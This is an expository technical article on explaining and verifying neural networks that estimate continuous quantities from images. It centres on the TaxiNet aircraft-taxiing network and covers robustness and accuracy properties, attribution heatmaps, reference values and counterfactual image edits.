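# Explaining and verifying neural networks that estimate quantities from images in safety-critical systems

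## What these systems estimate and how they differ from classifiers

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centreline of a runway or taxiway from a single camera image. Boeing developed it for Assured Autonomy, a research project of the US defence agency DARPA. A neural network computes its output through layers of simple arithmetic, using numerical weights learned from examples. Many of the best-known networks are classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, such as the name of a traffic sign. TaxiNet is a regression model, which outputs continuous quantities, in this case one in metres and one in degrees. Other regression models estimate the depth of each point in a scene, the steering angle for a car, or the position and orientation of one spacecraft relative to another.

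When a network's estimate is used to steer a vehicle, engineers and regulators want to know what in the image produced the estimate and how large its error can be. A large network has millions of weights, and nobody can find the answers by reading them. Researchers have built methods for explaining networks and for proving limits on their behaviour, but they designed most of them for classifiers.

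### From a runway image to a steering angle

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes the system as Boeing supplied it. The network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the cross-track error (the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). Both "errors" are deviations of the aircraft, not mistakes in the estimates. A hand-written controller turns the two numbers into a steering angle, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image from the new position. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

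The controller can be very simple. In a simulated version of the task, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used the rule

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where p is the estimated cross-track error, θ the estimated heading error and φ the steering angle. With θ at zero, an estimate of p = 2 gives φ = −1.48, a turn back towards the line, and p = 4 gives twice that angle. Nothing in the rule checks the estimate. If the aircraft is on the centreline and the network outputs 2 metres, the controller steers it off. Fremont and colleagues separated the two components by feeding the controller the true position and repeating the simulated runs that had failed. Every run then met the requirement under test, so the failures came from the network.

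The name "TaxiNet" refers more to a task than to a single network. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version with 24 layers that takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. That network's estimates were off by 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees on average. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network of about 100 layers and more than two million weights. Proof methods work poorly on networks of that size, so Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer trained a tiny one (*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2020). Proofs about it do not carry over to the large networks. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, shrank each image to 8 × 16 grey pixels and used only 32 nonlinear units.

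These are research systems, and most of their images come from the X-Plane flight simulator. Boeing (2025) has since tried automatic taxiing with a Cessna Caravan at a NASA site in California, but it describes the technology only as "sensors and advanced systems" and doesn't mention a neural network. Researchers still use the taxiing task as a benchmark for new methods, for example in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026).

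### Estimating position through known points

A landing system needs to estimate the camera's pose, meaning its position and orientation, rather than only a sideways distance. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this in two steps. A neural network first locates keypoints, which are known physical points such as the corners of the runway, and outputs the pixel coordinates of each one. A geometric solver then uses these pixel coordinates and the points' real-world coordinates to search for the pose from which the points would appear where the network put them.

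The keypoint network is still a regression model, but it estimates positions in pixels. A limit in metres on the aircraft's position must be converted, using the geometry, into a limit on the network's pixel error. The conversion is not constant, because small pixel errors affect the solved pose more strongly at low altitude. The design also allows a check that TaxiNet does not, since a bare estimate such as "3.2 metres" gives no sign of whether it is right. Four corners give eight pixel coordinates, while a pose has only six unknowns, so a badly misplaced corner will often fit no possible view of the runway.

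### What a classifier has and a regression model lacks

A classifier computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. The images on which the top two scores tie form the decision boundary. This boundary is a natural target for explanations, which can show what keeps an image on the "stop sign" side, and for proofs, which can establish whether a small change could push it across. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) point out in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that regression has no equivalent. No boundary separates 3.0 metres from 3.1, and zero on TaxiNet's scale is just the middle of the runway. Explaining an estimate therefore requires choosing a reference value to contrast it with, as in "why 3 metres and not 2".

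The winning score is also a rough measure of confidence. A score of 0.98 for "stop sign" suggests more confidence than a score of 0.41, even if neither is a trustworthy probability. An estimate of 3.2 metres includes no such measure, and a network can produce it from a sharp midday image or a nearly black one. Păsăreanu and colleagues wanted a check that would reject doubtful images during operation, but they could not use off-the-shelf checks, partly because TaxiNet is a regression model. Engineers can train a network to output an uncertainty as an extra number, and Valentin and colleagues do so for every keypoint coordinate. They warn that on unfamiliar images the uncertainty may be small while the estimate is badly wrong, a weakness that classifier scores share.

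A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but an estimated quantity is nearly always off by some amount. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) gives sample estimates from its own taxiing network: 3.91 metres where the truth was 3.94, 1.55 where it was 1.75, and 4.07 where it was 3.88. Whether any of these counts as a failure depends on the tolerance δ, the largest output error or output change that the system allows. Someone has to set δ using information from outside the network, namely the width of the pavement and the behaviour of the controller.

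Published limits for taxiing differ in size and in what they apply to. *Case Study* (Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) uses one set of limits for the error of the estimates and another for the estimates themselves. The other two studies in the table limit the aircraft's actual position.

| Study | What the limit applies to | Distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadron and colleagues, "correctness" | Difference between estimate and true value | 1.0 m | 5° |
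| Kadron and colleagues, "safety" | The estimate itself | 10 m | 90° |
| Fremont and colleagues | The aircraft's actual deviation | 1.5 m | none |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | The aircraft's actual deviation | 8 m | 35° |

The average errors that Păsăreanu and colleagues measured, 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees, exceed both tolerances in the first row. The limit in the second row is a weak check because Boeing's model contained code that kept its outputs within 10 metres and 90 degrees, so every estimate met the limit wherever the aircraft was.

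Some researchers avoid the problem by sorting the outputs into bins. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this with both outputs, and *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses five bins for cross-track error and three for heading. The bins serve as labels, so each estimate can again be counted as right or wrong. On Păsăreanu and colleagues' test images, the network picked the correct heading bin 67.5%, 95.7% or 51.6% of the time, depending on which of the three bins contained the true heading. However, binning discards the size of an error, because two estimates a centimetre apart can fall in different bins and two estimates a metre apart can fall in the same one.

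### A limit on change is not a limit on error

Verification researchers have studied robustness more than any other property. A classifier is robust if small alterations to an image don't change the label it assigns. Defining robustness requires a perturbation set, the set of altered images for which the property must hold. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses a common form of this set, which contains all images x′ that differ from the original image x by at most ε in any one pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, ε = 0.05 lets each pixel independently become brighter or darker by up to 5% of the full scale. Robustness is defined as follows for the two kinds of model, where f is the network.

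Classifier: f(x′) = f(x), the same label, for every x′ in the perturbation set.

Regression model: |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x′ in the perturbation set.

Wu and colleagues treat both as one formula, with δ set to 0 for labels. For a measurement, δ = 0 would be useless, because almost any change to the pixels moves the output a little. (Readers of Julian and colleagues will find the letters exchanged, with δ for the pixels and ε for the output.)

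Neither line includes the true value. Suppose a network always outputs 5 metres too much, so it outputs 5 when the aircraft is on the centreline and 7 when it is 2 metres out. The robustness property still holds if small changes to the image change the output only slightly. A network that outputs 3 metres for every image satisfies it even with δ = 0. Under Katz and colleagues' steering rule, if the heading estimate is correct, the network with the 5-metre offset makes the aircraft settle where the estimated cross-track error is zero, which is 5 metres to the other side of the centreline. That is more than three times the deviation Boeing allowed.

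Accuracy therefore needs a property of its own, with y for the true value:

|f(x′) − y| ≤ δ for every x′ in the perturbation set.

If the estimate for the original image is off by e, and no altered image moves the output by more than δ, then no altered image has an error above e + δ. The estimate for one of Wu and colleagues' images is off by 0.20 metres, so a proof that it moves by at most 0.5 metres would limit the error to 0.7 metres across the perturbation set. Calculating this limit requires knowing y for the original image, and the limit holds only if the alteration leaves the true position unchanged, as sensor noise does.

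Yang and Rinard (2019) observed in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* that robustness proofs specify the correct output only for the hand-labelled image in the middle of each perturbation set. They defined a simple simulated road and its camera mathematically, which fixed the possible true positions behind every image. This let them obtain error limits for every image the camera could take. Real runway images have no such definition, so Kadron and colleagues found it hard to prove their 1.0-metre property and turned to limits on the estimate itself. *Generate and Verify* (2020) states more generally that formal specifications are impossible for most of the properties people want from a network that interprets images.

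### Explaining, testing and proving

An explanation shows which parts of the image an estimate depends on, for instance by marking the pixels of the centreline. This can reveal that a network relies on the wrong thing, such as the aircraft's own shadow, but it cannot show that the estimate is correct, because a network can rely on the centreline and still be wrong by 5 metres.

Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what should happen. It can reveal failures but can't rule them out unless it covers every possible input. Fremont and colleagues simulated more than 4,000 taxi runs and found many in which the aircraft left the runway. Testing every input is infeasible even for the tiny network of Julian and colleagues. Its images have 128 pixels, so even if each pixel could only be ε brighter or ε darker, there would be 2¹²⁸ images to try, or about 3.4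 × 10³⁸.

Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set, even if the set is infinite. A verifier, the program that attempts this, returns a proof, a counterexample (a specific image that breaks the property) or no answer. A proof covers only the images in the set. When a model of the camera generates the set, as in Akinwande and colleagues' work, the guarantee holds for the real vehicle only to the extent that the model is accurate.

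A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property. A sound verifier can still fail to prove a true property. Suppose a network estimates 3.0 metres from the original image and between 2.8 and 3.3 metres from the altered images, and the tolerance is 0.4 metres. The property holds because all the estimates fall within the permitted range of 2.6 to 3.4. Many verifiers, however, compute an over-approximation, which is a simpler and usually wider range that is certain to contain the real one. If that range is 2.5 to 3.6, it extends beyond the permitted range, so the verifier returns no answer. The method is sound because the real range must fit whenever the wider one does, but it is incomplete because it fails to prove some true properties, such as this one.

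Complete verifiers close those gaps in principle, but in practice they can run out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, given 1,000 seconds per question, ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions about image classifiers. A verifier based on a sound method can also have errors in its implementation. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample, including the winner, which had one. Verifiers also usually reason about a full-precision network, while the deployed network runs on rounded arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits that difference to mislead every sound verifier its authors knew of, so a proof meant for an aircraft has to cover the arithmetic of the onboard computer.

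## Heatmaps that divide an estimate among parts of the image

Most explanations of image networks are heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by its attribution, a score for that part's share of the output. A classifier's scores have no natural unit, so people mostly use its heatmaps to see where the strong colours fall. If a network instead estimates a distance in metres, and the scores are also in metres and add up to the estimate, an engineer could learn that the painted centreline accounts for 2.5 of an estimated 3.2 metres and the grass verge for the other 0.7. How trustworthy these numbers are depends on how the method computes them and what value it compares the estimate with.

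### Three ways to compute the shares

Letzgus and colleagues recommend three methods for regression: the Shapley value, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the N parts of the image x. To find the share of part i, the method takes a subset S of the other parts, sets everything outside S to the values of a baseline image x̃ (often plain black), and records how much the output changes when part i returns. It does this for every possible subset and takes a weighted average:

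Rᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ f(x_S∪{i}) − f(x_S) ]

Here |S| is the number of parts in S, and f(x_S) is the output when only those parts keep their real values. The weights come from restoring the parts one at a time in random order. The number of subsets doubles with every added part, so the exact calculation becomes infeasible beyond about 15 or 20 parts. Users then have to use a random sample of subsets. Even the tiny taxiing network of Julian and colleagues has 128 input pixels.

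Integrated gradients needs no subsets. It fades the baseline image into the real one in small steps and measures at each step how fast the output changes with each pixel:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x̃ + t(x − x̃)) dt

The method is fast because each step yields a gradient for every pixel at once. However, it only uses images on one path, and the network may behave differently on other images.

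LRP starts from the output and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. A neuron k with score Rₖ divides that score among the neurons j in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed to its activation:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Zₖ) · Rₖ

where zⱼₖ is the contribution of neuron j to neuron k, and Zₖ is the sum of all contributions to k. If a neuron with a score of 2 metres had contributions of 3 and 1 from two neurons below, they receive 1.5 and 0.5 metres. One forward and one backward pass are enough, even for a large network.

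### Shares that add up

In all three methods, the scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. This property is called conservation.

Σᵢ Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x̃)

LRP satisfies this only if the network has no bias terms (constants added inside the layers) or the rule leaves them out. Because the scores add up to a value in metres, each score is also in metres, and an engineer can add the scores over any region. The scores in a plain gradient map are instead in metres per unit of brightness. They describe how sensitive the estimate is to each pixel, and their sum has no particular meaning.

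Multiplying by a constant can make the scores of any heatmap, even a random one, total 3.2. But rescaling doesn't change the ratios between the parts' scores, so if the original scores did not measure contributions, the rescaled ones don't either. Letzgus and colleagues concede that any method can pass the conservation test this way.

Some recent work on regression from medical images uses heatmaps whose values can't be read as parts of the estimate in its own unit. *Targeted Deep Regression* (2026), which estimates quantities such as organ volume and age from body scans, uses plain gradients. *Brain-PACE* (2026) computes integrated gradients for a network that estimates the time between two brain scans, but displays their absolute values. If two regions contribute +4 and −3 years, their contributions sum to 1 year, but the absolute values sum to 7. A map of absolute values shows where the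 influential regions are, but not whether they raise or lower the estimate.

### The estimate compared with what?

Letzgus and colleagues argue that the user has to supply the reference value as part of the question. They illustrate this with an auction in which the selling price is the higher of two bids, 1,100 and 900.

A reference of 0 means explaining why the price is 1,100 rather than 0. The higher bid adds 1,100 if it is counted first and 200 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 650. The lower bid adds 900 or 0, an average of 450. If the seller would keep the item at any price below 1,000, it is more useful to explain why the price is 1,100 rather than 1,000. The lower bidder would not have paid even 1,000, so the higher bidder accounts for the entire surplus of 100. The Shapley formula gives the same result when applied to the surplus, max(0, price − 1,000).

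| Calculation | Share of the 1,100 bid | Share of the 900 bid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, reference 0 | 650 | 450 | 1,100 |
| Shapley value, reference 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Reference-0 shares, scaled down to total 100 | 59 | 41 | 100 |
| Reference-0 shares, each reduced by 500 | 150 | −50 | 100 |

The last two rows have the right sum but the wrong shares, so we cannot simply adjust a heatmap made for one reference value to suit another. Even for a single reference, more than one division can conserve the total. Integrated gradients follows a straight path from two bids of zero. The 1,100 bid is always higher along that path, so the method assigns it all 1,100 and the other bid nothing. Both divisions conserve the total, but they differ by 450.

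For taxiing, comparing the estimate with 0 explains why the network puts the aircraft off the centreline at all, and that explanation may consist mostly of coarse features. An engineer worried about Boeing's limit of 1.5 metres might prefer to compare the estimate with 1.5, to find out what pushes it past the limit.

Explaining an estimate relative to a reference value ỹ means explaining g(x) = f(x) − ỹ instead of f(x). The Shapley value and integrated gradients then need a baseline image whose estimate is exactly ỹ, so that g is zero. Many images meet this condition, and each can lead to a different heatmap. Averaging over several of them makes the result less arbitrary but multiplies the computing time. Another option is to keep the old baseline and replace negative values of g with zero, as in the auction, but this only works if ỹ lies between zero and the estimate.

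Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, measured how much the baseline matters. They trained a network to take a map of one year's temperatures and estimate the global mean temperature with natural year-to-year variation removed. They explained one estimate, 15.4 °C for 2022, against each of four baseline maps.

| Baseline map | Network's output for it | Sum of the scores | Where the large scores lie |
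|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Mainly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

For the same network and the same estimate, the Himalayas are prominent in the heatmap when the baseline is 1850–1880 but unimportant when it is zero. Integrated gradients and an approximation of the Shapley value gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline, so the choice of baseline mattered much more here than the choice of method.

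In camera images, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, because the factor xᵢ − x̃ᵢ in the formula for integrated gradients is zero there. The aircraft's black shadow would score zero even if the network relied heavily on it. Mamalakis and colleagues point out that LRP in its usual form has the same problem, because it implies a baseline of zero that the user did not choose. A real runway image with an estimate of ỹ is a more meaningful baseline, but then differences in cloud or lighting between the two images also receive shares.

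### Retraining the network

LRP takes no baseline image, so the user cannot set the reference value by choosing one. Subtracting ỹ from the output only changes the bias of the last layer, which LRP treats as unexplained, so the heatmap stays essentially the same. Letzgus and colleagues therefore propose two ways of changing the network.

Retraining produces a second network ĝ that estimates the difference from ỹ directly. Training starts from the original weights and minimises

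Σₙ (ĝ(xₙ) − g(xₙ))²

over the training images for which g lies in a chosen band around the reference. The user freezes the last layer's bias, since otherwise training could simply shift it by ỹ and leave everything else alone. Training continues until the new network is as accurate as the original, and LRP then explains the new network. Its output is still in metres or years, so its scores are too.

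The drawback is that the heatmap describes a different network, which is a serious objection in a safety argument about the original. The retrained network may pick up shortcuts that the original lacks. It may also lose shortcuts that the original has, and then the heatmap hides a real weakness. In an experiment on molecules in the same paper, both networks estimated molecular energy about equally well, with average errors of 0.017 and 0.015 electronvolts. But when Letzgus and colleagues stretched one bond in a molecule, the original network's estimate changed by 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained network's by 2.46.

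### Restructuring the last layers

Restructuring avoids this problem because it rewrites the end of the network without changing what it computes. It requires the last two layers to be a layer of ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, followed by a weighted sum:

y = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ + b

where aⱼ is the activation of unit j and wⱼ its weight. The first step is to express the reference value as a set of reference activations ãⱼ, chosen so that Σⱼ ãⱼwⱼ = ỹ. Subtraction then gives

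y − ỹ = Σⱼ (aⱼ − ãⱼ)wⱼ + b

and each unit now has its own part of the difference to explain. Many choices of ãⱼ satisfy the condition. Letzgus and colleagues choose by "flooding":

ãⱼ = max(0, aⱼ − t)

with a single level t for all units, set so that the condition holds. Everything above the level goes into the reference, and each unit keeps at most t. Large activations, which tend to represent coarse effects, lose most of their size, while activations below t remain whole.

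The auction shows the effect. A small network can compute the higher of two positive bids as

y = ½(P₁ + P₂)⁺ + ½(P₁ − P₂)⁺ + ½(P₂ − P₁)⁺

where ⁺ marks a ReLU. For bids of 1,100 and 900 the three activations are 2,000, 200 and 0. The unit for the sum of the bids contributes 1,000 to the price and the unit for their difference contributes 100. With a reference of 1,000 the flooding level comes out at t = 100, and the reference activations are 1,900, 100 and 0. Both units now contribute 50, so the coarse effect no longer outweighs the fine one by ten to one. Under a version of LRP that counts only positive contributions, the two bidders receive 77.5 and 22.5. That is closer to the correct 100 and 0 than the 59 and 41 from scaling, though still some way off.

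A second step is necessary because LRP has no rule for a ReLU with a constant subtracted from its output. Writing ρ for the ReLU and u for its input, Letzgus and colleagues replace each such unit with three ordinary ones:

ρ(u) − ã = ρ(u − ã) + ρ(−u) − ρ(ã − u)

With u = 200 and ã = 100, the right-hand side is 100 + 0 − 0, which matches the left. With u = 50 and the same ã, the right-hand side is 0 + 0 − 50, and both sides are −50. Restructuring makes the last hidden layer three times as large but doesn't change the network's estimate, measured from ỹ, for any image. The reference activations depend on the weights of one output, so a network like TaxiNet would need to be restructured separately for its distance and angle estimates.

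### How well the two methods worked

Letzgus and colleagues tested both methods on five small datasets, including house prices and the progression of diabetes. They used tables with 4 to 13 features instead of images because they could compute exact Shapley values, their standard for comparison, only for such tables. They measured error as the squared difference from the Shapley values, scaled so that random scores with the correct total have an error of 1.

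Restructuring reduced the error by more than 22% overall compared with scaling the original scores, and by about 15% to 34% depending on the dataset. Retraining reduced it by 17% overall, but by only 3% on the house prices. Some errors remained large. For house prices with a high reference value, scaling had an error of 0.83, retraining 0.82 and restructuring 0.61, which is still more than half the error of random scores. The test also left out all cases where the estimate was below the reference value. Such cases would be common in taxiing, for example when asking why the estimate is 1 metre and not 2.

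The image experiment used a network that estimates age from a photograph of a face, with reference values of 10, 40 and 80 years. For a 96-year-old, all the facial features received positive scores with a reference of 10, while the scores concentrated around the eyes with a reference of 80. A 50-year-old's heatmap was nearly blank with a reference of 40. A baby's hat became more important as the reference rose, perhaps because the network associated it with white hair. Letzgus and colleagues judged these results by eye, on three example faces. For estimates below the reference, they used a modified flooding rule that the numerical test had not covered.

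A plausible explanation can easily be wrong. *Plausible Is Not Proven* (Ali, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) examined explanations of errors in depth estimation, using labels rather than heatmaps. Each label named a likely cause for a region of large error, such as a reflection or an object's edge. The labels agreed with the consensus of five human raters only at chance level, and only one of four experiments that edited the images supported its label.

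In *XpertAI*, a follow-up to the face experiment, Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024) did check a heatmap by changing the image. Their method cuts the output into slices and explains each one separately. With slices of 1 metre, an estimate of 3.2 metres becomes 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2, and the user can request a heatmap for just the slice between 2 and 3 metres. For faces with an estimated age above 77, the ordinary heatmap gave the mouth a positive score, but the heatmap for the highest slice gave it a negative one. They then covered the eyes or the mouth with the same region from an average, younger face. The younger eyes consistently lowered the estimate, but the younger mouth raised it in many cases, which is consistent with the mouth's negative score.

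### Scoring a heatmap by deleting pixels

The usual numerical check of a heatmap is a deletion test, which replaces pixels with baseline values, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and plots the output after each replacement. For a classifier, the score for the label should drop quickly if the heatmap is good. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) explains that this criterion does not carry over directly to estimates, because an estimate can rise and fall as pixels are replaced and need not be near zero at either end of the curve.

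Contributions with opposite signs cause much of the trouble. Suppose an estimate of 3 metres consists of three parts worth +4, −3 and +2, and the baseline output is 0. Deleting the parts in order of absolute size takes the estimate from 3 to −1, then to 2, then to 0. The curve zigzags even though the heatmap is perfect. Hama and colleagues sort by signed value instead. Deleting +4, then +2, then −3 lowers the estimate as fast as possible, giving 3, −1, −3, 0. The reverse order raises it as fast as possible, giving 3, 6, 4, 0. They then measure the area between each curve and the straight line from its first value to its last, with gaps above and below the line cancelling. The gaps add up to 7 for either signed order and 2 for the order by absolute size. If the parts don't interact, the area for a random order is 0 on average.

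Even when parts are sorted by signed value, a heatmap with exact Shapley values can score worse than one with wrong values. Suppose part 1 alone adds 3 metres to the estimate, part 2 adds 2 and part 3 adds 1, but parts 1 and 2 overlap, so together they add 3.5 metres rather than 5. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Adding the parts from the highest value to the lowest gives estimates of 3, 3.5 and 4.5 metres. Adding part 3 before part 2 gives 3, 4 and 4.5 metres, which scores better.

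Letzgus, Müller and Montavon used this area score on their own image task, in which a network places handwritten digits on a continuous scale. To stay close to the question asked, they replaced pixels with pixels from real images whose value matched the reference. Slicing the output improved LRP's score by 51% and integrated gradients' score by 7%. The choice of method mattered more, since integrated gradients scored 0.93 without slicing and LRP scored only 0.56 with it.

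Deletion tests also have the baseline problem, because the tester has to replace the deleted pixels with something. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which compares heatmaps for classifiers, averages its scores over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements. *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024), a benchmark that includes regression on tabular data, replaces deleted values with zero and leaves the effect of that choice on the scores to further research.

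The most serious limitation of a deletion test for heatmaps in metres is that it uses only the order of the scores. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that methods with markedly different score sizes can get similar results for this reason. A heatmap that assigns 2.5 metres to the centreline and one that assigns it 0.5 would get the same test result if they ranked every pixel alike. Checking the sizes requires a case with a known answer, which real runway images don't provide. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon created such a case by adding power losses of known size to data from a wind turbine. Plain LRP overstated the losses, and slicing brought the scores much closer to the true values.

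### Outputs made of several numbers

The three formulas explain one number at a time, but a depth network outputs a number for every pixel, and a separate heatmap for each pixel would be too many to read. *Disentangled Latent Transformer for Interpretable Monocular Height Estimation* (2022) reduces a map of estimated heights to one number by adding up the values in a small window, then applies integrated gradients to the sum.

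A heatmap of a sum of outputs can miss changes that matter. Suppose a landing network's estimate of the left runway corner shifts 3 pixels to the left and its estimate of the right corner shifts 3 pixels to the right. The runway now appears 6 pixels wider, which affects the estimated position, but the sum of the two horizontal coordinates stays the same, so a heatmap of that sum would attribute nothing to the pixels that caused the change.

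Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, studied this problem for networks that estimate directions and rotations. They prove that for directions, every smooth way of reducing the output to one number has points at which it misses all small changes in direction. They also describe the opposite error, in which a heatmap assigns scores to pixels that have no effect on the estimate. For example, a gaze network may output three numbers, which a fixed formula converts into a direction by discarding the length of the vector. A heatmap computed from the three numbers can highlight pixels that influence only the length. In synthetic images where one half controlled the direction and the other half only the length, a common method placed 72% of its scores on the irrelevant half. This was close to a worst case, because separate branches of the network processed the two halves.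 The error almost disappeared when a single network processed both.

Bin Zaqy and Bent's remedy is to compute the heatmap through the conversion formula and combine the effects in all directions in which the estimate can move. On photographs of faces, deleting the 10% of pixels ranked highest in this heatmap moved the estimated gaze by 6.5°, compared with 4.5° for a heatmap of the summed raw numbers. For the orientation of objects, the average movement over nine deletion levels was 63°, compared with 49°. Covering one patch of the image at a time and measuring how far the estimate moves is much simpler, and it did better still on the gaze task, though they compared the techniques on only one trained network. They did not test keypoint networks.

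## Altering the image to learn what moves the estimate

It is easier to establish how a change to an image affects the estimate than to establish how much each pixel in a heatmap truly contributed to it. If painting out the aircraft's shadow lowers the estimate from 3.2 metres to 2.4, the effect of that edit is 0.8 metres. Engineers can choose an estimate and search for an image that produces it, or choose an edit and record the resulting estimate.

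### Searching for an image with a chosen estimate

A counterfactual is a version of an image changed so that the model gives a different, chosen output. For a regression model, the user has to choose a target output ỹ, because there is no change of label at which the search can stop, as there is with a classifier. This target serves the same purpose as a heatmap's reference value. Methods that accept a target value are still uncommon. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026), for example, steers an image towards a target class rather than a target value.

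The search balances two aims:

minimise over x′: (f(x′) − ỹ)² + λ · d(x′, x)

The first term is small when the estimate for the edited image x′ is close to the target. The second is small when x′ is close to the original image x, and λ sets how much that closeness counts.

A search that may change any pixel usually finds noise. TaxiNet's colour images of 360 × 200 pixels contain 216,000 brightness values. Suppose changing one value over its full range moves the estimate by 0.003 metres on average. Changing every value by 1/255 of the range, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, could then move the estimate by 216,000 × 0.003 / 255, or about 2.5 metres, if the effects add up. The edited image would look the same as the original. Searches for a network's worst error exploit this weakness, but an engineer can't learn from the result which feature of the scene matters.

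The usual remedy is a generative model, a network that produces realistic images. Many such models can rebuild an image from a code, a fairly short list of numbers that describes its content. The search then changes the code z instead of the pixels, and G(z′) is the image that the generator makes from the new code:

minimise over z′: (f(G(z′)) − ỹ)² + λ · d(z′, z)

*Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (Ha and Bender, 2025) presents two methods that use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images by removing it in small steps. The code-based method, Diff-AE-RE, follows the second formula. The other method, AC-RE, searches over pixels. It adds noise to each candidate image and removes it again before the regression network processes the image, which filters out much of the fine adversarial pattern. At the end, AC-RE keeps the areas that changed most and restores the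 rest.

The choice of distance mattered a great deal. Ha and Bender found that the code-based method made aggressive and partly meaningless edits without a distance term. Measuring distance in pixels left both the image and the estimate almost unchanged. They settled on the sum of absolute differences between the two codes, with λ = 10⁻⁵. AC-RE has no distance term, because every version they tried kept the estimate from moving.

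Both methods were tested on synthetic images of a red square, where the network estimates how red the square is, and on photographs of faces, where it estimates age. For the faces, the target age was 80 if the person was young and 10 if the person was old.

| Measure | AC-RE (pixels) | Diff-AE-RE (code) |
|---|---|---|
| Squares: error in the square's colour | 0.13 | 0.167 |
| Squares: error in the background colour | 0.012 | 0.032 |
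| Faces: disagreement with a second age network | 0.260 | 0.184 |
| Faces: recognised as the same person | 93.1% | 80.1% |
| Faces: attributes changed, out of 40 | 2.68 | 3.61 |

The pixel-based method changes less, but the third row shows that a second network, trained separately for the same task, disagreed with the first by about 0.25 on an age scale of 0 to 1. The networks' ordinary error was only around 0.05, so much of the change in estimated age was specific to the network being examined. This suggests that the filter let some adversarial noise through.

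In *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*, Atad, Schinz and colleagues (2024) had already used a similar generator on medical scans without needing a search. They trained a linear classifier on the generator's codes to separate healthy scans from diseased ones, then fitted a straight line that converts a code's distance from the classifier's boundary into a severity grade. To show a scan at a chosen grade, they calculate the distance for that grade, move the code at right angles to the boundary until it is that far from it, and generate an image from the new code. This method explains a predictor that works on the generator's codes, so it can't explain an existing network that takes pixels, such as TaxiNet.

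### Small and large requests

Requesting a small change in the estimate can produce a different kind of edit from requesting a large one. Ha and Bender took a face with an estimated age of 20 and requested versions with target ages of 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80. For a target of 40, the code-based method mainly added an earring, and it also changed the smile and nose. At 60, the jaw and neck changed shape, the hair thinned and wrinkles appeared. At 80, the lips and eyebrows became thinner and the lower teeth disappeared. An engineer who asked only for 80 could easily have overlooked the earring among the other changes.

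The estimate was already 20, so the request for 20 served as a check. The code-based method did not change the image, but AC-RE still made small changes because its final clean-up step always runs. Faint marks in AC-RE's other edits may therefore be unrelated to age.

When a network estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline, a request to move the estimate from 3.2 metres to 3.0 might produce an image with a slightly brighter line edge. A request for 0 might produce an image with the centreline in the middle, which is what the camera would record from another position. That edit changes the true position along with the estimate, so it reveals no fault. An edit reveals a fault when it changes the estimate but not the true quantity, as when adding an earring to a face raises the estimated age.

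### Changing one thing at a time

A counterfactual search often changes several things at once, so its result is best treated as a hypothesis to test. The code-based method frequently added glasses to make young faces look older. Ha and Bender tested this by adding glasses to sample faces with a separate image editor and running the age network again. The estimated age rose by about 7 years on average and by 11 in one case. They compared the edited faces with the originals, not with faces whose eye region the editor had redrawn without glasses, so some of the 7 years could come from changes to the skin around the eyes.

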